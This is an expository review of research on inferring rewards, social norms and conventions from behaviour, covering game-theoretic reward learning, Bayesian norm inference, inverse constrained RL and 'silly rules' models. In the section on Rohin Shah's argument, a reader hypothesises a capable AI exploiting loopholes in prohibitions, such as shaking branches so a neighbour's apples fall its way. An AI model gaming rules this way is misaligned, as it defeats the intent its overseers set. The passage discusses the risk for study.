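The learner may not need the true rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) considers a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it. It rates an inferred reward as good enough for planning if a leader who relies on it does almost as well as one who knows the follower's true reward. Some confusions are harmless by this standard. For example, a robot that only drives among traffic that keeps right can plan equally well whether it thinks the other drivers like keeping right or do so because everyone else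 does.

Passive observation can fail to meet even this lower standard. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a learner that only sees the follower respond to one fixed strategy cannot reliably find a nearly optimal plan, however long it watches. The best plan may involve a strategy the follower has never faced. In their method, the leader instead chooses at each step the strategy that should reveal most about the follower's reward. The leader's loss then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, and they prove that no method can achieve a faster rate. In a simulation of rangers and poachers, their method roughly matched or beat the alternatives, including some that could sample directly from an equilibrium.

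A robot could test whether someone prefers handshakes or is only conforming by sometimes bowing and sometimes offering a hand. Someone who prefers handshakes would keep offering her hand, while a conformer would copy the robot. This experiment is easy and safe, whereas driving on the left where others drive on the right would be dangerous. However, it tests only her response to the robot. If she shakes hands because onlookers expect it, the robot's bow does not change their expectations, and she will seem to prefer handshakes.

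### Whether noise makes the equilibrium unique

The same payoffs can support driving on either side, so a learner cannot tell from them which side people will use. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by assuming noisy choice. In a quantal response equilibrium, each person is more likely to take better actions, and each person's choice probabilities are the correct noisy response to everyone else's. Freihaut and Ramponi say that adding this noise ensures a unique equilibrium, and Villin and Dimitrakakis also describe these equilibria as unique for a given reward function.

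The driving example contradicts this. With t = 0 and noise of 1, the share p of drivers who keep right must satisfy

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b(2p − 1).

An even split is always a solution, because it makes both sides of the equation 0. As p rises from 0.5, the left side initially grows at a rate of 4 and the right side at a rate of 2b. If b is 2 or less, the left side stays larger and there is no other solution. If b is greater than 2, the right side is larger at first, but the left side grows without limit as p approaches 1, so the two must be equal again at some p above 0.5. By symmetry, they are also equal at some p below 0.5. For b = 4.05, the three equilibria are near 0.98, 0.5 and 0.02. The large-population condition in *Quantal Response Equilibria in Binary Choice Games on Graphs* (Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov, 2019) gives the same threshold.

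The even split would not last. If 51 percent of drivers kept right, the noisy response would be 52 percent, then 54 percent, and so on up to 98. The other two equilibria are the familiar conventions. Since b measures the coordination benefit relative to the noise, enough noise would make the equilibrium unique. For these drivers, the noise would have to roughly double. But the only equilibrium left would be the even split, with people driving on either side at random, so when nobody prefers either side, the equilibrium is unique only if there is no convention.

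A mild taste for one option does not reduce the game to a single equilibrium. With b = 4.05, there are three equilibria for any t between about −1.1 and 1.1. In a town of reluctant drivers, with b = 6 and t = −1.87, the equilibria are at 98 percent driving, about 75 percent and close to zero.

Game theorists have long known about this. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) describes a critical level of noise above which coordination games with two players and two actions have only one equilibrium. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) shows the number of equilibria switching between one and three in a game like the choice between golf and opera. It also describes how a gradual change in tax rates can move players to a better equilibrium, where they remain after the old rates return. Players can therefore behave differently before and after the temporary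 change, even though their payoffs are the same.

Freihaut and Ramponi took the uniqueness claim from a 2021 paper by Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues on competition between agents. Noise does guarantee a single equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) studies reward inference in that setting. But such games have no conventions, because the players can't both gain by matching each other's choices. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate their claim with a stag hunt that pays each hunter 3 for a shared stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. The game has one equilibrium with the noise they chose, but with noise of 0.25 for both hunters it has more than one, including one in which each hunts stag only about 3 percent of the time.

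Some results hold despite this mistake. The theorem on altruism starts from equilibria that the learner has observed, and its proof holds whether or not others exist. Bergerault and colleagues need only the follower's response to a given strategy to be unique, and with noisy choice it is. The mistake matters for learners that test a candidate reward by computing "the" equilibrium it would produce, as one of Villin and Dimitrakakis's two methods does. Given the conformers' true payoffs, the computation could return 2 percent, or 50 percent if it started from an even split. The observed town would then look extremely improbable, and the learner might reject the true payoffs in favor of the enthusiast's, which have only one equilibrium, at 98 percent. The learner would then have mistaken a convention for a taste even though it modeled the whole game. Villin and Dimitrakakis's other method can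 avoid this by checking only whether the observed choices are good responses to one another.

### Unknown influences and sanctions

The main objection to this view is that the procedure starts from a list of players and actions, so the analyst must already know who affects whom and which sanctions exist. Suppose that police in both towns fine drivers who break the local rule, and that avoiding the fine is worth s. The log-odds of keeping right are then 0.96b + t + s in the right-driving town and −0.96b + t − s in the left-driving one. Comparing the towns still shows that t is 0, but it gives only the sum 0.96b + s = 3.89, not b and s separately. The data fit drivers who care about matching and never face a fine, but also drivers who care only about the fine. A learner with no police in its model would choose the first explanation and predict that ending the fines would change nothing. It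 would also mistake a sanction that favored the right in both towns for a taste for driving on the right.

The sanctions behind a convention can be harder to identify for thank-you notes than for traffic, where everyone knows about the police. A guest who sends no note may face only a remark someone makes behind their back, which a record of what hosts and guests do would not include. The analyst also has to choose a theory of behavior. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026), which applies these methods to traffic, calls the choice of equilibrium concept a central challenge. Leaving the structure of the game open is not practical either. Freihaut and Ramponi cite earlier work showing that the inverse problem is NP-hard when that structure is unknown, so no efficient general method is known.

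Defenders of the view can reply that these things can be modeled too. In *Discrete Games in Endogenous Networks* (2017), people choose their connections as well as their actions, so the model covers who affects whom. In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) go further and infer the incentive rule itself. They object that multi-agent IRL "conflates agent preferences with mechanism-induced payoffs", as when a learner mistakes the effect of a toll for a dislike of the road. Their method uses a neural network to represent the rule that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, and fits it to how agents adjust their behavior over time, which is information that a settled equilibrium does not contain. In simulations with tolls and subsidies, the method recovered the differences between payoffs, which are all that can be inferred from choices in their model. For conventions, this suggests studying newcomers as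 they learn a practice, or a country in the weeks after it changes its rule.

The reply shows that this approach can in principle infer sanctions, but it does not separate them from tastes. The agents in An and Du's model want only the rewards set by the incentive rule. If real people also had tastes, the method would record those tastes as part of the rule, which is the reverse of the error it was meant to correct. To separate the two, a learner would need to see sanctions change while the practice around them stayed the same, as on a road that police had stopped patrolling. If the sanction were gossip about people who don't send thank-you notes, someone would first have to suspect that the gossip existed.

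## The view that shared norms should be inferred alongside individual desires

A learner that models a whole game has to know in advance who affects whom and which sanctions exist. Another approach needs less of this knowledge because it assumes that people in a group share norms but have different desires. If many people with different tastes all do the same inconvenient thing, a norm probably explains it, but if only one of them does it, she probably likes doing it.

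Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, introduce the idea with a visitor to a foreign cafeteria that has no signs about trays. A diner carries her tray to a return point at the far end of the room. She may enjoy returning trays, or people there may expect it of her. Another diner leaves his tray on the table, and someone scolds him. Most visitors would then have a fair idea of the rule but know little about what any of these people like.

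### Three trays

To illustrate the inference, suppose the visitor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the cafeteria has a norm of returning trays, and that 20 percent of people would want to return a tray even without a norm. A diner returns her tray with probability 0.9 if the norm exists or she wants to, and 0.1 otherwise.

If the norm exists, the chance that any given diner returns her tray is 0.9. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26. By Bayes' rule, each returned tray multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.9/0.26, or about 3.5.

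| Diners who have returned trays | Chance that the norm exists | Chance that the first diner wanted to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 75% | 32% |
| 3 | 91% | 24% |

When the visitor has seen only one diner return her tray, taste and a norm explain it equally well. Seeing the next two diners return theirs makes a norm much more likely. It also changes what the visitor should think of the first diner, even though she has done nothing more. Because a norm would account for her behavior, the visitor has less reason to think she wanted to return the tray, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

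If a fourth diner leaves his tray behind, the chance of a norm falls from 91 to 58 percent. If someone then scolds him, and scolding is ten times as likely where the norm exists, the chance rises to 93 percent. A returned tray is also stronger evidence of a norm when returning it is inconvenient. If the return point were so far away that only 5 percent of people would want to make the trip, a single returned tray would raise the chance of a norm from 20 to 62 percent.

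Inferring shared norms alongside individual desires avoids counting each driver's choice to keep right as separate evidence of a personal preference. A million drivers keeping right are together evidence of a single convention in their town.

### Whether people reason this way

Tan and Ong tested the idea on 200 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant read two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, unaware that Casey is watching. Casey can ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

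The study compared three models of how people might connect norms, desires and actions. In the fully connected model, a norm changes what people want and also influences their actions directly, for example through the prospect of disapproval. In the joint-effect model, norms and desires both influence actions but are independent of each other. In the desire-mediation model, a norm affects actions only by changing what people want. Tan and Ong also tested two reduced models, one without norms and one without desires.

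For each story, four groups of participants estimated the quantities the models needed, such as how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if there were a norm but Bailey did not want to. A fifth group, of about 50 people, judged how likely the norm and the desires were, given what the characters did. Tan and Ong then calculated the correlation between each model's conclusions and the fifth group's judgments, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

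| Model | Returning trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The littering results favor the fully connected model. The desire-mediation model did worse because it attributed littering mainly to Avery's desire to litter, so the probability it assigned to a norm existing stayed too high.

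The tray results are harder to interpret. The participants' estimates favored the fully connected model. They thought people would be more likely to want to return a tray if a norm existed, which counts against the joint-effect model. They also thought a norm would make Bailey more likely to return the tray whether or not Bailey wanted to, which counts against desire mediation. Yet both of those models matched the fifth group's judgments better than the fully connected model did. Even the model without norms tied with the fully connected model, although it cannot estimate whether a norm exists. Tan and Ong suspect that people's ideas about norms vary too much for averages to show which model is right.

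The experiment also tested only part of the reasoning in the cafeteria example. Each story had one person who could comply and one who could enforce, so participants combined a violation with a rebuke but never saw several people comply in turn. Many were already sure the norm existed before anyone acted, so seeing compliance could do little to increase their confidence. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the test in a setting where people don't know the norms.

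A footnote sets aside mere statistical regularities, on the grounds that people can learn them by direct observation. It leaves to other research how people infer what they ought to do from what most people do. But for conventions, that inference is the hard part, because either a taste or a norm could produce the same regularity.

### Learning the rules of an orchard

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built the assumption that norms are shared into artificial agents. The agents live in a simulated world of apple orchards beside a river. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so somebody has to clean it. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

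A norm in this world is a rule that classifies an agent's behavior as compliant or not. Some rules are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. Others are obligations, which an agent must meet within a set time. For example, a cleaner must clean the river once it is more than 30 percent dirty. An agent's norm-augmented reward for an action is

R′ = R − Σ p(rule) × C(rule) × v(rule),

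where R is what the agent gets from the action itself. The sum runs over all the candidate rules, p is the agent's confidence that a rule is in force, C is the cost it attaches to breaking that rule, and v is 1 if the action breaks it and 0 if not. An apple is worth 1, an action costs 0.01 and breaking a prohibition costs 1. An agent that is certain of the rule about territories therefore loses 0.01 by taking a neighbor's apple, and leaves it alone. To simplify planning, the agents in the main experiments didn't weigh costs by confidence. They obeyed a rule in full once their confidence in it reached 0.95, and otherwise ignored it.

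Oldenburg and Tan gave the learner 68 candidate rules (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations) and an initial confidence of 0.05 in each. The learner watched other agents and used Bayes' rule to update its confidence, based on how likely their actions would be if they were pursuing apples while obeying a given rule. It assumed the same kind of noisy choice as in the driving example. Raising its confidence in a rule from 0.05 to 0.95 takes evidence that favors the rule by a factor of 361.

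An exact calculation would have to consider every possible set of rules, and 68 rules can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets. The learner therefore used a mean-field approximation, updating each rule separately as if it were the only one that could be in force.

In the main test, a learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps while they practiced five norms. Learners that work by trial and error, without a model of the world, have needed millions of steps to acquire norms. After 300 steps, this learner had adopted 83 percent of the norms on average (its recall), but only 32 percent of the rules it had adopted were real norms (its precision). These figures imply that it followed about 13 rules, about nine of which were not norms. Precision had fallen from 47 percent a quarter of the way through, while recall had risen from 25 percent.

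The experiment also posed an easier problem than separating norms from tastes. Every agent valued apples equally, and the learner used those values to predict what the others would do. The formula for the norm-augmented reward can include individual desires, but the learner never had to infer any.

### Why it learned too many rules

The learner inferred some false rules about situations that never arose. The cleaners washed the river regularly, so the learner never observed anyone moving while it was more than 55 percent dirty. The learner inferred that agents must not move when the river is that dirty. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

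Other false rules overlapped with real ones. The list had separate rules for cleaning the river when dirt reached 30 percent, 35 percent, and so on up to 60 percent. A cleaner who always responds at 30 percent also complies with the other six rules, so all seven fit what the learner sees.

A learner that considered the rules jointly would recognize that one of them is enough to explain the agents' behavior. Suppose that two rules each start with a probability of 0.05, and that the behavior is 1,000 times as likely if at least one is in force as it is if neither is. If the learner updates each rule separately, both rise to 0.98 and it adopts both. If it updates them together, each rises only to 0.51, although the learner is 99 percent sure that at least one is in force. The joint calculation allows one rule to explain away the other, as the norm explained away the first diner's taste, but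 the mean-field approximation does not.

The number of false rules depended little on how many norms the agents practiced. When they practiced only one, precision fell to 0.06 and recall to 0.57, which again implies about nine false rules. With two, three or four norms, the figures imply about 11 or 12. Many of the errors therefore probably came from the world and the list of candidates rather than from the norms themselves.

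The learner also missed a real norm. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples, but a farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4, because it had no way to distinguish a rule that people find hard to follow from one that doesn't exist.

In another experiment, three learners started with no norms. Each treated the others' behavior as possible evidence of rules and tried following rules that might be in force, which gave the others more behavior to learn from. The group settled on rules that nobody had designed. The original five norms had raised the group's total reward and kept the orchards from drying out, but many of the new rules had no function. One rule, which apparently emerged in 6 of the 13 runs, prohibited moving while facing east.

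Oldenburg and Tan call these rules silly, although no agent enforced them, and note that rules with no function may help keep a system of norms stable. They attribute the rules mainly to the agents' built-in dislike of breaking norms. This is a problem for anyone who wants to put many such learners together, because if one learner mistakes an accident for a norm and others copy it, the norm comes to exist.

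More recent work tests language models on related tasks. *Reading the Room* (2026) has a newcomer infer what each other agent believes about a hidden norm. *NormGym* (2026) found that models' beliefs about a norm improved most after the models broke it themselves and hardly at all after they watched others comply. If that holds generally, language models make little use of the evidence that the shared-norm approach relies on.

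### Tastes that everyone shares

In the cafeteria, the visitor assumed that each diner's wish to return trays was independent of the others'. Three diners all wanting to would then be a coincidence, so the norm soon became the better explanation. But people in a group often want the same things, such as staying dry in the rain.

Suppose the visitor still starts with a 20 percent chance of a norm, but also allows a 5 percent chance that practically everyone in this cafeteria likes returning trays and would do so with probability 0.9 whether or not there was a norm. Both explanations predict the same behavior, so the norm stays four times as likely as the shared taste however many trays the visitor sees. After thousands of trays, the visitor would be 80 percent sure of the norm and 20 percent sure of the shared taste, a ratio set entirely by the starting probabilities.

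A scolding would be some evidence of a norm, but it could also reflect the enforcer's own desires, which Tan and Ong's models include. Casey, for example, might ask Bailey to return the tray because Casey likes clean tables. A pure convention also doesn't need sanctions, so a learner that waits for a scolding may never get the evidence to tell a convention from a shared taste.

The driving example shows how the assumption affects the three errors it might correct. Suppose a learner splits each driver's log-odds of keeping right into a part shared by the town and a personal part, and assumes the personal parts average zero. If everyone keeps right on 98 percent of trips, the shared part is 3.89 and every personal part is 0.

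| Everyone in the town is | True taste for the right | Taste the learner infers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a conformer | 0 | 0 | correct |
| an enthusiast | 3.89 | 0 | misses a liking |
| a reluctant driver | −1.87 | 0 | misses a dislike |

The learner no longer mistakes conformity for enthusiasm, but it does this by assuming that no taste is shared by everyone, so it gives the same answer for all three towns. This is most worrying for the reluctant drivers, who would all be better off if the town changed sides. Where everyone follows a practice that most privately dislike, as may have happened with female genital cutting in Burkina Faso, the learner would record a norm and no opinion about it. That is better than recording approval, but it still misses the dislike, which matters most to the people concerned.

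Differences between individuals can also mislead the learner. Suppose one conformer is more cautious than her neighbors and keeps right on 99.5 percent of trips. Her log-odds are 5.29, so the learner attributes to her a personal taste for the right of 1.40. She actually has no such taste but a larger b, about 5.5 instead of 4.05, and in England she would keep left more reliably than her neighbors would.

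The requirement that behavior go against people's apparent interests rules out some of these mistakes. A learner that accounts for people's desire to stay dry can explain umbrellas without a norm. However, the requirement works best for norms of fairness or cleanliness, which require people to give something up. A driver who keeps right where everyone else does gives up nothing and may save her life. Unless the learner accounts for that, it will infer a rule against driving on the left, when she actually has a reason to do as others do.

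### Norms that only some people follow

The opposite problem, mistaking a norm for a preference, arises when the norm applies to only one role. Suppose a cafeteria worker wipes the tables because it is her job, and three diners do not wipe them. A visitor who starts with the same numbers as for the trays, and considers only norms that cover everyone, will put the chance of such a norm at 0.2 percent and the chance that the worker wants to wipe tables at 69 percent.

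If the visitor notices her apron and treats the staff as a separate group, the diners' behavior is no longer evidence against the norm. But that leaves only one person to observe, so the norm and personal taste are again equally likely explanations, at 46 percent each. The visitor needs to observe a second worker to tell which is more likely. A learner therefore needs to know which groups share norms, and the smaller the groups, the less evidence it has about each.

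Roles also increase the number of candidate rules. Oldenburg and Tan's list contains 12 basic obligations to clean or pay, and each could apply to any of three roles, making 36 in total.

Their agents had trouble with role-specific norms even though the list included them. An experiment on how norms pass between generations used six agents, two in each role, that lived for a limited time. When one died, a newcomer with little confidence in any rule replaced it. A prohibition against taking too many apples, which applied to everyone, survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the role-specific obligations faded even when agents lived for 600.

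A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, but that may be only part of the explanation. Every ten steps, the agents in this experiment chose again which uncertain rules to follow. If they left out an obligation, they abandoned the task halfway, which gave newcomers even less to observe.

A group may also have no common norm yet. Yu and Thompson (2026) studied this situation in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, with 674 pairs of people. The members of each pair repeatedly chose from six virtual parking spots without knowing each other's choice. They paid heavily if they picked the same spot and got a discount if they picked different spots of the same color. Before starting, each person learned a strategy that an earlier pair had developed, such as taking turns getting the cheapest spot in a color.

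When the members of a pair had learned different strategies and could not confer halfway through, they tended to simplify or lose what they had learned. The simpler strategies were unfair because the same person always took the better spot. Pairs who could confer preserved the more complex strategies much better, even when their members had started with different ones.

A learner that observed one of the simplified arrangements might infer that both players had always shared that norm, or that the player who kept giving up more didn't mind doing so. But she may have started with a turn-taking rule and dropped it because her partner had learned something else. The shared-norm assumption fits a settled group much better than one whose members are still working out what to do, and conventions usually begin in unsettled groups.

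### Inferring constraints

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, a relative of IRL, addresses a similar problem by inferring what people refuse to do to get what they want. If an expert who wants the shortest route takes a longer one, something on the shorter route is probably off-limits. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same behavior. Most methods therefore assume that the learner already knows the reward.

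A learner that sees an expert do only one task tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by using a variety of tasks. A constraint that holds across tasks is more likely to be real. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. In a simulated maze with ten goals, a learner that saw routes to only one goal inferred walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks, while one that saw routes to all ten roughly recovered the real walls. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) reports a parallel result for rewards. It separates the reward for a particular task from a "common-sense" reward for behaving as expected, and finds that the learner needs several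 tasks to recover a useful common-sense reward.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) drops the assumption that the learner knows what people want. Its method treats any behavior as unsafe unless it is a mixture of behaviors it has seen. This is cautious, but Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only replay what experts have done and may do very badly at a new task.

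Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, come closest to inferring norms and desires together. They simulated 20 routes across a small grid, half by travelers who liked grass and half by travelers who liked rocks, and did not tell the algorithm which were which. No traveler could enter the water. The algorithm grouped the routes by taste, then looked for unvisited squares that would make the observed routes more likely if they were off-limits. It correctly marked the water as off-limits, but it also marked several ordinary squares that no traveler had a reason to visit, which is the same mistake the learner in the orchard made about the dirty river.

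Whether a learner represents a norm as a constraint or as a penalty also affects what it does in new situations. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a short route is worth 10 and a longer one is worth 9, but the expert always takes the longer one. A learner could conclude that the short route is closed, or that it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5. Suppose the longer route is worth only 8 in another place. The learner that inferred a constraint still takes it, but the learner that inferred a penalty takes the short route, which it values at 8.5.

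A penalty seems to describe driving better than a constraint does, since people will cross to the wrong side to get around a fallen tree if the road is clear. But neither a fixed penalty nor a constraint depends on which side other people use. Observing people in a variety of tasks doesn't reveal that their choice of side depends on other drivers, because people in Boston keep right whether they are going to work, to school or to the shops. Oldenburg and Tan's learner could eventually give up the rule in London, because each car it saw on the left would reduce its confidence that the rule was in force. A learner that had stored the rule as a permanent constraint would keep right there unless its designers had tied the constraint to Boston.

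## The view that AI systems should learn norms whatever their content

A self-driving car moved from Boston to London needs to know which side of the road to use and what will happen if it uses the other. It can drive well without knowing whether Londoners prefer the left. Some researchers think that any AI system joining a community similarly has to learn what people there allow and forbid, but doesn't have to settle which of their rules express deep values and which are arbitrary. On this view, the car would have no reason to record driving on the left as a preference.

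### Knowing what not to do

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued for a version of this view in 2019. He divided the problem of learning values into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He thought ordinary AI research would keep making systems better at their tasks, and that catastrophes would come from systems that don't know what to avoid. Systems can learn much of this from norms, because most norms are prohibitions. A system that respected them wouldn't need to know what the ideal future looks like. People would stay in charge, use AI systems as tools, and have time to work out their values before handing AI a task as large as settling space.

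Shah expected norms to be easier to learn than values. Values are hard even to define, and people don't fully know their own, but children everywhere learn not to litter, not to take other people's things, and what not to say in public. Researchers can also check whether a system follows a familiar norm. He claimed that following norms is easier than learning human values in full, though not necessarily easier than other approaches to safety, and that it may be enough to avoid catastrophe. He also admitted that norms are awkward to express as something for a machine to maximize, because they rule out actions without picking a best one.

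He suggested that existing methods could be a starting point. If a carpet is clean, for example, a machine could infer that people don't walk on it in muddy shoes. This is reasonable, but the carpet may be clean only because it hasn't rained. The learner in the apple orchard made a similar inference when it concluded that nobody may move while the river is very dirty.

One reader replied with the example of driving. People who want to drive safely develop a norm about which side of the road to use, and a machine that learns the norm directly doesn't have to develop it again. A robot that had learned only that people value safety, and that either side would do, might drive on the left where people drive on the right.

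Another reader worried that a capable system with a goal would look for the nearest way around any prohibition. If told not to pick a neighbor's apples, it might shake the branches until the apples fell on its own side of the fence. Shah thought this very likely if the norms were fixed in advance. He thought it might be fine if the system kept learning and norms changed as fast as the world did, but said it was too early to tell. People do extend their rules to close loopholes, but usually only after noticing them.

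### Filling the gaps in instructions

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, support learning norms for a different reason. They compare a machine's reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what an agent should do in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, don't know the best response to many of them, and couldn't put all of it into words.

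Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. A homeowner who hires a cleaner doesn't need a clause about not breaking the vases. A reward function has the same gaps, but a machine can fill them only if it can consult the same law and custom. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this argument to language models. A complete contract for a language model would need the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and response, and there are too many pairs to list.

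Writing a community's norms into a machine by hand would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because the norms also have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can read and predict how a community will respond to an action, whatever its rules are. They regard this ability as necessary for aligning AI with human values, whereas Shah argued that following norms might be sufficient to avoid catastrophe. Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other, because a system might need this ability to be aligned and still be dangerous with it.

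### How a pointless rule can carry information

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues against designing machines to learn only the rules that protect people. It uses the example of a machine that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá people of Brazil.

Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows in warm smoke. Much of this does nothing for hunting. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A machine using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) might learn the steps that make an arrow fly and leave out the rest. But one man makes his arrows much longer than everyone else's and uses bright feathers, and the others mock him for it. He is also the only man who doesn't socialize with the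 rest of the village. His isolation may have other causes, but the mockery suggests that using dark feathers is a rule and not just a habit. A machine that ignored this rule would offend the people it made arrows for, even if the arrows worked well.

To explain why groups keep such rules, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a group whose members rely on one another for enforcement. An important rule directly protects someone, as a speed limit does. A silly rule, such as a dress code, does not. Some members punish every violation of either kind and the others never punish, but nobody knows how many punishers there are. Each round of the model goes as follows:

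1. Each member decides whether to stay in the group or leave for good with a payoff of 0.
2. Those who stay form random pairs, and punishers pay a small cost to signal that they will punish.
3. In each pair, one member becomes the potential victim and the other a bystander. Chance decides whether a silly rule or an important one applies.
4. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher, and breaks it otherwise.
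5. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.

Ignoring the payoff lost to signaling, a member benefits from staying in the group if more than half of its members are punishers. Each member starts as if she had already met α punishers and β non-punishers, and estimates the share of punishers as α/(α + β). After each meeting, she adds 1 to α if her partner was a punisher and to β if not. She learns as much about her partner from an encounter over a dress code as from one over theft, and the dress code encounter puts nobody at risk.

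In the model, silly rules add interactions without replacing important ones. If 90 percent of a group's interactions involve silly rules, its members have ten interactions in the time that a group without silly rules has one.

The extra interactions matter most when something shakes people's confidence. A confident member might start with α = 30 and β = 20, and an anxious one with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8. Both estimate that 60 percent of the group are punishers. After meeting one non-punisher, the confident member's estimate falls to 59 percent and the anxious member's to 40 percent, which is low enough to make her consider leaving. The table shows how often an anxious member's estimate would be on the wrong side of 50 percent after 10 interactions and after 100, the number that a group with 90 percent silly rules would have in the same time.

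| True share of punishers | Better choice | Wrong after 10 | Wrong after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | stay | 17% | 2% |
| 40% | leave | 37% | 3% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members at each setting and found that silly rules helped members stay in sound groups and leave failing ones. When 60 percent of members were punishers but members had lost confidence, about 75 percent of the groups with 90 percent silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40 percent were punishers, and members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up within a few time steps, while the others took longer.

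They also prove that when signaling is free, the harm to members from not knowing how many punishers there are shrinks toward zero as the proportion of silly rules approaches 100 percent. Suppose only one interaction in 10,000 involves an important rule. A member could watch 100 interactions before deciding whether to leave, with only about a 1 percent chance of meeting an important one in that time.

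The advantage disappears when signaling causes a large loss. At a loss of 0.02 per interaction, a punisher in a group with 95 percent silly rules loses 0.4 for each important interaction, which is worth at most 0.2 to her on average. In the simulations with that loss, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly even though their members were confident and most were punishers.

The argument also depends on the same people enforcing both kinds of rule. If the neighbor who mocks bright feathers would ignore a theft, an observer can't learn from her mockery whether property is safe. This assumption is plausible for a small village, but much less so for a city where different people police clothing and fraud.

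A learner should therefore keep silly rules, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think it should treat them like any other rule. Silly rules can vary from place to place for no reason, while important ones usually vary for a reason. A system that misses this will be too confident that the next town has the same dress code and not confident enough that it has rules against speeding. In an emergency, when nobody can follow every rule, it may also reduce compliance with both kinds equally. A system that learns norms whatever their content still needs to know which ones are arbitrary, and it can't tell from enforcement alone, because people enforce both kinds.

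### Practice at punishing

The agents in that model already know how to punish and have to learn only how many others will punish. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that start out knowing nothing and see their world only as colored pixels.

Each population had 12 agents, and eight of them took part in each episode of 1,000 steps. They gathered berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, every further berry was worth only 1 point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the drop. Agents could also fire a beam, which lost the user 20 points and the target 35.

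Köster and colleagues compared three sets of rules. The first had no taboos, the second had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and the third added a taboo on a harmless berry. When an agent ate a taboo berry, the other agents saw it change color, but it couldn't see the change itself. Whoever hit it with the beam then gained 15 points instead of losing 20.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With a taboo on the poisonous berry they did, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects, and the group eventually earned more points even after subtracting those lost through punishment. Adding the taboo on the harmless berry increased earnings further, but only for a while. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each set of taboos and divided the training into ten periods. Populations with both taboos earned significantly more than those with only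 the taboo on the poisonous berry in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, but the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

The order in which the agents learned explains this. They first stopped shooting at innocent agents, then got better at hitting violators, and finally ate fewer taboo berries. A second taboo gave them more violators to practice on early in training. Punishing takes the same skill whichever berry the violator ate, but to comply, an agent must learn to recognize each forbidden berry separately. When Köster and colleagues put single agents in an empty room with one object, those from populations with both taboos were quicker to punish a violator and better at avoiding the poisonous berry.

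Among the populations with one taboo, those that punished more early spent much less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). With both taboos the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance, so comparing the sets of rules gives stronger evidence. An earlier report of the experiment, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), adds that some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into shooting at innocent agents, while those with both did not. The pointless taboo tended to help more when the harm was harder to trace, though not consistently.

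The researchers supplied both the taboos and the reward for enforcing them, so these experiments do not show how a group would come to have a silly rule. A second useful taboo might have given the agents just as much practice. In response, the 2021 manuscript *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* suggests that people can invent silly rules whenever they like, but need to understand what causes harm before they can add a useful one. It also acknowledges that the burden of upholding pointless rules may count strongly against them in the real world.

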